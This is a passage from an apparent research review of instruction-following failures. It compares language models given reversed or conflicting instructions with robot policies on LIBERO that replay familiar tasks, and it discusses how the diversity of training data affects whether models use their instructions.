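The rates for different tasks are not directly comparable because random guessing would produce a different rate on each. A model that picked one of four options at random would choose the correct one 25% of the time, and a random choice between two sentiment labels would fail 50% of the time. The 9-billion-parameter model's rates on RACE-Middle and financial news are close to these figures.

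On financial news, however, the model's rate averaged 57% across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. That is possible only if one wording produced a rate below 10% and another a rate above 80%. The model was therefore not simply guessing. It could reverse the label, but whether it did depended on the wording.

On all three multiple-choice datasets, the 2-billion-parameter model had a higher failure rate than the 0.8-billion one. The larger, better model may have had a stronger tendency to choose the correct option, as in the Inverse Scaling tasks. Alternatively, more of the smallest model's correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which a new instruction could easily change.

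The pattern reverses among larger models on MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, where the 27-billion-parameter model returned the undoubled answer more than three times as often as the 9-billion-parameter one. But the two rates cover different problems, because each includes only those that the model solved under the standard instruction. The larger model solved about 34 more problems and failed to double about 24 more answers, so the increase could come entirely from problems that were too hard for the smaller model. Comparing the models on problems that both could solve would test this.

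The failure rate on the maths problems counts only responses that repeat the original answer, so a model that returned some other wrong number instead of the doubled answer would appear to have followed the instruction. The first two MultiArith rates are also weak evidence because the two smallest models solved fewer than 20 of the problems.

Like the sentiment results, the multiple-choice and maths results are limited to one model family and no written reasoning. The multiple-choice scores also depend only on the first token. If a model would have started with "The correct option is B, so I choose C", this method ignores that sentence and records whichever letter has the highest score at the start. This makes scoring consistent, but the recorded answer may not match what a user would see.

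### Separating lack of knowledge from ignored instructions

In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used a different method to find out why a response was wrong. They took multiple-choice questions from five datasets and asked models to change the correct answer in a simple way, such as printing it in capitals or adding one to it. The models wrote out their reasoning first.

A program then compared each response with lists of likely errors. Suppose the correct option is "copper", a wrong option is "iron", and the instruction is to spell the correct answer backwards:

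| Response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| reppoc | The model knew the answer and followed the instruction |
| copper | It knew the answer but did not follow the instruction |
| nori | It followed the instruction but chose the wrong answer |
| iron | It made both errors |
| repoc | It may have tried to reverse "copper" and misspelt it |

The program could classify about 80% of errors. A misspelling such as "repoc" would probably remain unclassified, because the lists cannot include every possible mistake.

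All the models did much worse than when they only had to give the letter of the correct option. Scores fell by an average of 36% for GPT-4o, 53% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 91% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The strongest models made fewer knowledge errors but still made many instruction errors.

Scores fell by 5 to 20% even when the additional instruction did not apply to the question. For example, a model told to add one to the answer if it was a number should have left "copper" unchanged. A learned default cannot explain this drop, because the familiar answer was the right one, so the instruction must have interfered in some other way.

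These models are about two years old, and later ones handle some of the same requests much better. In the 2026 study, when asked to double the answer, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model gave the original number on only 1.4% of the ASDiv problems it could solve.

### Training on mathematics can make models less obedient

The thinking models did better on most reversed instructions, but training a model to reason can make it worse at following instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems with one to three verifiable constraints each. The constraints include answering in Chinese, using no commas and ending with a given phrase. They require the model to change how it usually writes a solution, but do not conflict with solving the problem.

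Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models and counted a response as successful only if it met every constraint. The best, Qwen3-14B, succeeded on 50.71% of prompts. These models also date from 2025 or earlier.

To study the effect of training, they took four Qwen2.5 models and trained them on maths in several ways. The results for the general 7-billion-parameter model were typical, in percent:

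| Additional training | All constraints met | Average on maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Fine-tuning on long worked solutions | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a small reward for marking the reasoning | 14.52 | 24.80 |

The share of prompts with all constraints met fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training method. We would expect this when only correct solutions are rewarded, because a model loses no reward by ignoring every other instruction. However, the scores started at only 9 to 16%, so we can learn little from the experiment about what happens to models that already follow constraints well.

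Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. When they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met all of them on 59.29% of prompts, up from 43.81%, so it had been able to meet many of the constraints it first missed. But its maths accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

The distance between the instruction and the question might also help explain why the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model failed far more often on RACE-Middle than on ARC-Challenge. RACE-Middle puts a reading passage between the two, while ARC-Challenge has no passage. The datasets also used slightly different instructions, so this explanation is only a possibility.

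The benefit of thinking on Inverse IFEval may be consistent with the MathIF results. Thinking lets a model consider an unusual instruction before it answers, but training on maths may teach it to think about the maths instead. Written reasoning did not fully solve the problem in earlier models either. When Li and colleagues asked models in 2023 to reason before applying swapped labels, performance still varied greatly with the label words.

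### Indirect evidence from frontier models in 2026

Newer frontier models sometimes ask a clarifying question instead of giving either the usual answer or the requested one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports how six models responded to 100 items involving conflicts of values. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully on all 100, and GPT-5 on 93. Claude Opus 4.7 complied fully on only 35 and asked a clarifying question on 60. Llama 3.3, a much older model, asked one on 42. A test that accepts only "positive" or "negative" could not record a clarifying question.

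More capable models are not always more compliant. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 followed an instruction in a coding project less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a single comparison on one codebase and, according to the paper, might reverse elsewhere.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found a similar order of models on questions about the effects of policies. When the correct answer was counter-intuitive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.5% and Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model, scored 64.8%. GPT-5.2 did best. The study tests whether a model relies on what seems likely, not whether it follows a conflicting instruction, so it is only loosely related to the Qwen3.5 results.

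### Four reasons for giving the familiar answer

When a model that knows the answer is Paris chooses it despite being told to choose a wrong option, there are at least four possible causes:

| Cause | What may have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Not understanding | The model does not take "answer incorrectly" to mean that it should avoid Paris | It succeeds when the wording is clearer |
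| Inability | It cannot find the correct option and then choose another without writing anything down | It succeeds when it can work in steps |
| Learned default | It understands and can do the task, but the usual answer is still the most probable | More training on conflicting instructions changes the answer |
| Deliberate refusal | It has learned not to give false answers, even on request | It explains its objection when it can answer freely |

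A fifth possible cause is that the model didn't know the answer. The failure rate rules out most of these cases, and so do Murthy and colleagues' error lists, which also show when a model applied an instruction to the wrong answer. Neither method separates all four causes in the table.

If the 9-billion-parameter model can reverse sentiment labels under one wording, its failure under another is probably not due to inability. It might have misinterpreted the other wording, or that wording might have been too weak to override the usual answer. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

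Inability is a more plausible explanation for the maths problems, because the models had to solve each problem and double the result without showing their work. Even choosing a wrong option may be difficult for a small model if it has to find the correct option and reject it before writing its first token. Repeating the test with written reasoning would help to show whether the models were unable to follow the instruction or were giving a learned default answer.

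Refusal is hardest to detect when a test restricts the possible answers. A model that would otherwise decline to give a false answer still has to assign a score to each answer letter, and the correct one may score highest. Free responses are more informative. When Zhang, Lei and colleagues told Doubao-1.6 to get only one of five easy questions right, it answered all five correctly without objection, which looks more like default behavior or a missed instruction than a refusal. Claude 4 Opus clearly attempted to follow a different instruction but miscounted, putting four typos in a sentence that should have had three.

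GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 64.6% on the English questions overall but only 32.6% when asked to give wrong answers. It might strongly tend to answer correctly, or its training might have discouraged false statements. Researchers would need to read the responses, not just the scores, to tell which.

The evidence that a failure is a learned default therefore comes mostly from ruling out other explanations. More direct evidence would come from changing the training and seeing whether the default changes too. In the string-rewriting experiments, for example, models stopped copying their input by default when they were trained on enough different rules. For robot policies that replay known tasks, the question is likewise whether different training would change the default.

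None of the language-model studies in this section varies the diversity of the training tasks. Fu and colleagues changed the training, but only by adding mathematics. Inverse IFEval compares finished models that differ in many ways. The five Qwen3.5 models come closest to a controlled comparison, since Farajidizaji and Raina describe them as sharing a post-training recipe. If the smaller models saw the same variety of tasks as the largest one, that variety was not enough to make them follow conflicting instructions. The comparison can't show whether more variety would have helped.

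## 2026: whether findings about goal-conditioned agents hold for language models

If each kind of input always comes with the same instruction, adding more training tasks doesn't necessarily make a model rely on its instructions. In 2025 and 2026, robotics researchers studied this problem in robot policies that take instructions in words. Those policies are the closest link between agents such as the one in CoinRun and instruction-tuned language models.

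### What the training data can distinguish

Suppose a training set has two kinds of input, film reviews and recipes, and two instructions. In a paired design, each kind of input has its own instruction:

| Input | "Classify the sentiment" | "Translate into French" |
|---|---|---|
| Film review | In training | Never in training |
| Recipe | Never in training | In training |

If every review in the training data comes with an instruction to label it, and every recipe with an instruction to translate it, a model could learn either to follow the instructions or to ignore them and always label reviews and translate recipes. Both policies give the same response to every training example, so they have the same loss. They differ only on combinations missing from the training data, such as an instruction to translate a review.

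Adding a thousand more kinds of input, each with its own instruction, doesn't change this. The policy that ignores instructions now has to recognise 1,002 kinds of input, which may make it harder to learn, but it still fits the training data perfectly.

In a fully crossed design, reviews and recipes each come with both instructions equally often. A policy that ignores the instruction can then do no better than give each of the two responses a probability of 1/2, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its average loss. If only 1% of each kind of input comes with the unusual instruction, the penalty shrinks to 0.056. The two policies then differ little in average loss, as they do in a maze game when levels that distinguish them are rare.

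The general version uses conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the task T remains once we know the input x:

H(T | x) = −Σ p(x) p(t | x) log p(t | x)

The sum runs over inputs and tasks. It is zero in the paired design and ln 2 in the fully crossed one. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, apply the idea to robots, with v for the scene, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action:

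I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much information about the action the instruction adds to the scene. It must be close to zero if the scene reveals the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) had already derived that if H(ℓ | v) is at most ε, the best policy that sees only the scene has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that also sees the instruction. *APT* (2026) gives the same derivation and argues that training favours the scene-only policy because it is simpler, a preference that is plausible but doesn't follow from the inequality.

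Lian and colleagues checked how far a policy can get without instructions. They trained one with the instructions hidden on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and compared its success rates with those of an ordinary policy:

| LIBERO suite | Tasks per scene | Instruction hidden (%) | Instruction given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 1 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | 1 | 86.0 | 92.0 |
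| Goal | 10 | 9.8 | 97.4 |

On Goal, 9.8% is about what a policy would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random. The high scores on the other suites show only that those suites can't be used to test whether ordinary policies ignore their instructions.

Extending the argument to language models is an inference. The inequality holds for any variables, but none of these papers measures H(T | x) for a large instruction-tuning collection. T must represent the task rather than its wording, because paraphrases of one request never call for different responses. x must represent a kind of input, such as film reviews, because most texts appear only once in training. Even if H(T | x) is low, a model may still learn to use the instruction.

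### A language model trained under one fixed rule

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on language models. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" in the training prompts, then renamed them in the test prompts, using 1 for up and 2 for down, for example.

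Both models' success rates fell to zero. Lin and colleagues then kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, and the rates returned to about 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they used the names from training instead of those in the prompt.

For comparison, the researchers trained models with four random words as the names of the moves in each example. The prompt explained which word meant which move. The table gives success rates in percent:

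| Model and training | Usual names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | New names in prompt, scored by the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Qwen, varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| Llama, fixed names | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Llama, varied names | 91 | 89 | 91 | 85 | 0 |

The identification argument predicts this result. A model can ignore that part of the prompt without doing worse when the names are fixed, but not when they are random. The scores are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its average on these same tests, but this selection can't explain a difference between 0 and 84%.

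A similar effect appeared in a card game where the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In the original training data, the jack, queen and king always counted as 10. Varying these values in training raised Llama's success rate from 0 to 64% when the three cards counted as 5, but only to 10% when they counted as 12. The model also did badly when ordinary cards had larger numbers, so the arithmetic was probably the obstacle. When the training examples also included written reasoning, the success rates rose to 93% and 90%, respectively.

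### Robot policies that replay a familiar task

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on models pretrained on images and text. These policies take camera images and an instruction, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, and output arm movements. The researchers tested π0.5, which has about 3.4 billion parameters, and GR00T-N1.7. Both were already fine-tuned on LIBERO, which has four suites of ten tasks each.

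They altered the tests in four ways. A reworded instruction or an object with a new appearance usually leaves the required movement unchanged. Swapping the positions of objects or asking for something else calls for a different movement. These are the average success rates over the four suites, in percent:

| Test | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 93.1 |
| Reworded instruction | 95.6 | 92.2 |
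| New appearance | 87.0 | 77.4 |
| Swapped positions | 27.1 | 0.9 |
| Changed task | 25.6 | 20.2 |

The released code for the altered tests gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new task, so any policy would have appeared to ignore the change. Chen and colleagues corrected this error before running their tests.

A success rate doesn't show what the arm did when it failed, so an annotator classified 381 further trials of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions:

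| What the arm did | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the original task | 200 | 52% |
| Followed another task from training | 59 | 15% |
| Combined parts of different tasks | 5 | 1% |
| Met the changed requirement, at least approximately | 101 | 27% |
| Made no coherent movement | 16 | 4% |

The policy followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the 381 trials. That share rises to 87% without the 90 trials in which the familiar movement could still have been right. A second annotator labelled 117 of the trials and agreed with the first about 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T-N1.7 followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests and met the changed requirement in 14%.

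The 59 trials in which the arm carried out another training task show that a new instruction to π0.5 can change what the arm does, but the arm often makes the wrong familiar movement. Chen and colleagues call this instruction-action binding.

The policy also uses its cameras, though not always to choose the right object. In nine trials, the researchers kept the instruction the same, swapped the named object with another, and then moved that second object 10 cm. The arm went to the wrong object's new position every time.

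The identification argument also applies when going from goal-conditioned agents to language models. The LIBERO demonstrations for each instruction covered a narrow range of movements, so a policy that looks up a movement from the instruction fits them as well as one that finds the named object. The closest equivalent in text may be a model that recognises a standard puzzle and gives the usual solution even though a detail has changed.

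In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of shortcut among six policies trained for LIBERO. They kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. Three policies went to the location they had always gone to for the scene's original task. The other three, including π0.5, usually went to where the requested object had been in training. Both shortcuts fit the demonstrations, so which one a policy learns must depend on something else, such as its design or earlier training.

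### Changing the policy's internal state

Chen and colleagues also examined the internal workings of π0.5. One part processes the images and the instruction and stores the results, which another part uses to generate movements.

They took 45 trials in which a changed instruction had led the arm to carry out another training task. For each, they compared the stored values with those that each of the ten training instructions would have produced in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 trials, the closest match was the instruction for the task the arm carried out. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22.

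To test whether the stored values affect the movement, they replaced those values throughout each trial with ones computed from another task's instruction and opening image. The part that generates movements received the replacements, while the camera still showed the original scene and the instruction stayed the same. They did this four times for each of 50 pairs of tasks. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of the 200 control trials. With GR00T-N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200 trials.

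Neither policy ever completed the other task. This isn't surprising, because the replacement was frozen at the opening image, which cut off the live view. It also changed the visual information along with the instruction. In a narrower test, the researchers kept the scene fixed and replaced the values for a single prediction. The predicted movement shifted more towards the substituted task's demonstration than towards those of other tasks (cosine similarity of 0.44 versus 0.18). The experiments show that these values influence where the arm goes, but not that they contain everything the policy needs to pursue a goal.

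Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the ability to locate a moved object can survive alongside the familiar response. In π0.5, the instruction reaches the movement generator directly and also by way of the image representation. They blocked each route in turn and ran 200 trials with the target in a new place:

| Change to π0.5 | Trials in which the arm reached the moved target |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
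| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

In the original scenes, the policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. The direct route therefore adds little in familiar scenes and pulls the arm to the wrong place in changed ones. On a larger test, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. The language-model studies of conflicting instructions have no comparable evidence that a familiar response overrides an ability the model still has.

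### Adding scenes that need a different action

More demonstrations of the same kind did not help. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 for 30,000 steps on 25%, 50% or 100% of the original LIBERO data. Between 25% and 100% of the data, success with swapped positions rose from 53.6% to 55.4% on Spatial but fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on Object. On every suite, success with swapped positions or a changed task stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks. They used only one training seed per amount of data.

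They then added scenes in which the same instruction required a different movement. They mirrored or shifted a scene, transformed the demonstrated path to match, and kept the result only if the arm succeeded. Their full method also put each demonstration and its counterpart in the same training update.

This raised average success with swapped positions from 36% to 59%, using the same number of steps and batch size. Adding the data alone raised it to 56%, so the pairing within updates contributed little on average. GR00T-N1.7 improved from 0.9% to 19.7% with the added data. However, it also trained on all four suites together, while the original version had trained on each separately.

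A test on a physical robot compared three policies, each trained on 400 demonstrations. One trained on a single arrangement of objects, and the other two trained on four arrangements, with 100 demonstrations of each. With the objects in positions absent from the training data, the single-arrangement policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. The four-arrangement policies succeeded in 30 trials without pairing and 35 with it. This is the same trade-off as in the string-rewriting experiments, but the robot test varied the situations for each instruction rather than the number of instructions.

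One version of the added scenes reduced success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. It mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in nearly the same parts of the image. The policy had to imitate two incompatible movements given the same instruction and an almost identical view. Mirroring from left to right avoided the loss, as did adding a shift. The equivalent mistake in instruction tuning would be to include opposite labels for similar reviews without an instruction that explains the difference.

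The benefits also depended on what the added scenes varied. When a Spatial instruction named a new destination, the original policy still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 trials, while the retrained policy did so in only 3. But when the instruction named a different object, both policies usually picked up the same bowl as before. Every Spatial instruction in training had named that bowl. Instructions in the other suites named other objects, but learning to use object names there had not carried over to Spatial.

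Researchers can also weaken the link between scene and task without new demonstrations. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes training without visual cues that reveal the task. Lian and colleagues instead rewarded actions that give information about the instruction that the scene doesn't, which raised the success rate in an unfamiliar simulator from 55.2% to 66.5%.

These experiments show that a policy can respond to language and still fail to follow a new instruction. But the policies were fine-tuned on only 40 tasks in LIBERO, and on one form of instruction with four objects on the physical robot, so the experiments don't test what happens when an agent trains on a vast range of goals, as in XLand.

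### Training that selects among policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, examine what reinforcement learning does when a language model already contains several policies. They write the model as a weighted mixture:

π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

If training can change only the policies' weights in the mixture, it raises the weights of those with the highest reward on the training prompts. When two policies tie for the highest reward, training can't use reward to separate them. The researchers prove that the one with the larger starting weight then increases its lead over the other as long as the mixture still contains lower-reward policies.

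They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt carries label A and refuses when it carries label B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

They then applied reinforcement learning to prompts with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

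Adding more kinds of training prompts did not prevent the failure. In a larger version with six labels and 20 policies, each policy answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on three labels selected the policy that answered under exactly those labels, and accuracy on the other three fell to zero.

The experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can select a language-model policy that fails elsewhere, but the researchers had planted that policy. They hadn't included a general policy that answers under every label, so training couldn't select one. A general policy would have tied with the narrow one on the training prompts, and by the researchers' theorem the starting weights would have favoured one or the other. The experiment therefore can't show how often ordinary training would choose a narrow policy over a general one.

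### The three propositions on language models

The evidence supports the claim that training on a wide range of instructions enables a model to follow new ones. The string-rewriting and Sokoban experiments support it most directly, because the models could succeed only by reading a new rule or new names in the prompt. But both experiments tested new versions of a familiar operation. Results on new types of task are weaker evidence, because models can often work out such a task from the input and the permitted answers alone.

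Hewitt and colleagues got pretrained models to follow many ordinary requests by training them on responses alone, or on one narrow task such as writing poems. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion from the string experiments is therefore too strong for pretrained models, because it says that language models generalize to unseen instructions only after training on a large and diverse set.

The claim that **variety does not remove a proxy if the training data never separate the proxy from the instruction** has not been fully tested. Lin and colleagues' fixed-name models fit the claim, because they did not learn to read the names of the moves despite training on thousands of different puzzles. But Lin and colleagues did not test whether adding unrelated instruction tasks would help. The robot's failure to use object names on Spatial also fits, though its policy was trained on few tasks.

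The largest Qwen3.5 model usually reverses sentiment labels when told to, which may be evidence against the proposition. If its training contained no such requests, it must have learned from other tasks to follow an instruction instead of giving the usual answer, and that would contradict the proposition. The study that tested the model did not examine its training data, so we don't know whether it contained such requests.

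Language-model experiments partly support the claim that a few distinguishing cases can remove the proxy if training gives them enough weight. Distinguishing cases clearly worked in Sokoban, but every training example there had new names, so the experiment doesn't show whether 1% or 10% would have been enough. The closest result on small numbers is LIMA's improvement after six examples with formatting constraints, but those examples didn't conflict with a familiar task.

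The effect of extra weight is also untested for conflicting instructions. On robots, pairing counterparts in the same update added 2 to 5 points on three LIBERO suites and nothing on the fourth. In another simulator, CALVIN, the original data already contained suitable counterparts, and pairing them raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%. None of these language-model experiments used minimax regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested on agents. That method would need a reliable reward for the responses and a program that writes conflicting instructions.

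### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference is that the CoinRun agent had no pretraining. Lin and colleagues' models mostly used the new names correctly early in their training on Sokoban, but lost this ability as training on fixed names continued. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore remove intended behaviour that pretraining supplied.

The argument in *APT* that training favours ignoring the instruction also assumes that the action-generating part of the robot policy starts from random values. An instruction-tuned language model has no such untrained part, so this effect should be weaker. But pretraining gives language models defaults that a CoinRun agent could never have, such as completing a famous quotation in the usual way.

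Whether a model learns from examples or from rewards matters less than one might expect. Reinforcement learning lets a model try different responses, but only to the training prompts, so it doesn't fill in missing combinations of input and instruction. When Chen and colleagues trained the standard π0.5 policy further with rewards on the original tasks, its success with swapped positions and changed tasks moved by less than 4 points.

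In Sokoban, what the training examples covered mattered more than the training method. With new names, the Qwen model trained with rewards scored 55 to 76%, while imitation of bare answers scored zero. But the reward-trained model had first trained briefly on written reasoning, and imitation of written reasoning alone scored 22 to 80%. When the training examples also varied the names, imitation scored 97 to 100%. The use of rewards in the agent experiments is therefore not a strong reason to dismiss them.

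The structure of language is one reason to expect better results from language models. A model that has learned what "opposite" means in other contexts may apply it to sentiment without having seen the combination. XLand's agent did much the same with its goals. But the instruction's structure helps only if the model uses the relevant word, and π0.5 often didn't use the object's name. In *Only-IF*, shared structure was also not enough when the training rules were too alike.

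Task length can make robots look either worse or better than language models at following instructions. A robot can choose the right object and then drop it, so its success rate understates how often it follows the instruction. Chen and colleagues' labels largely avoid this problem by recording what the arm tried to do. A robot also gets new images as it moves and has many chances to change course, while a language model scored on its first token has none. First-token tests may therefore overstate how often a model gives the familiar answer in ordinary use.

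Model size may account for some of the apparent difference between robots and language models. π0.5 has about 3.4 billion parameters, which puts it between the 2- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, and those also gave many familiar answers to conflicting instructions. The 27-billion-parameter model gave far fewer, but none of these robot experiments tests a policy of that size.
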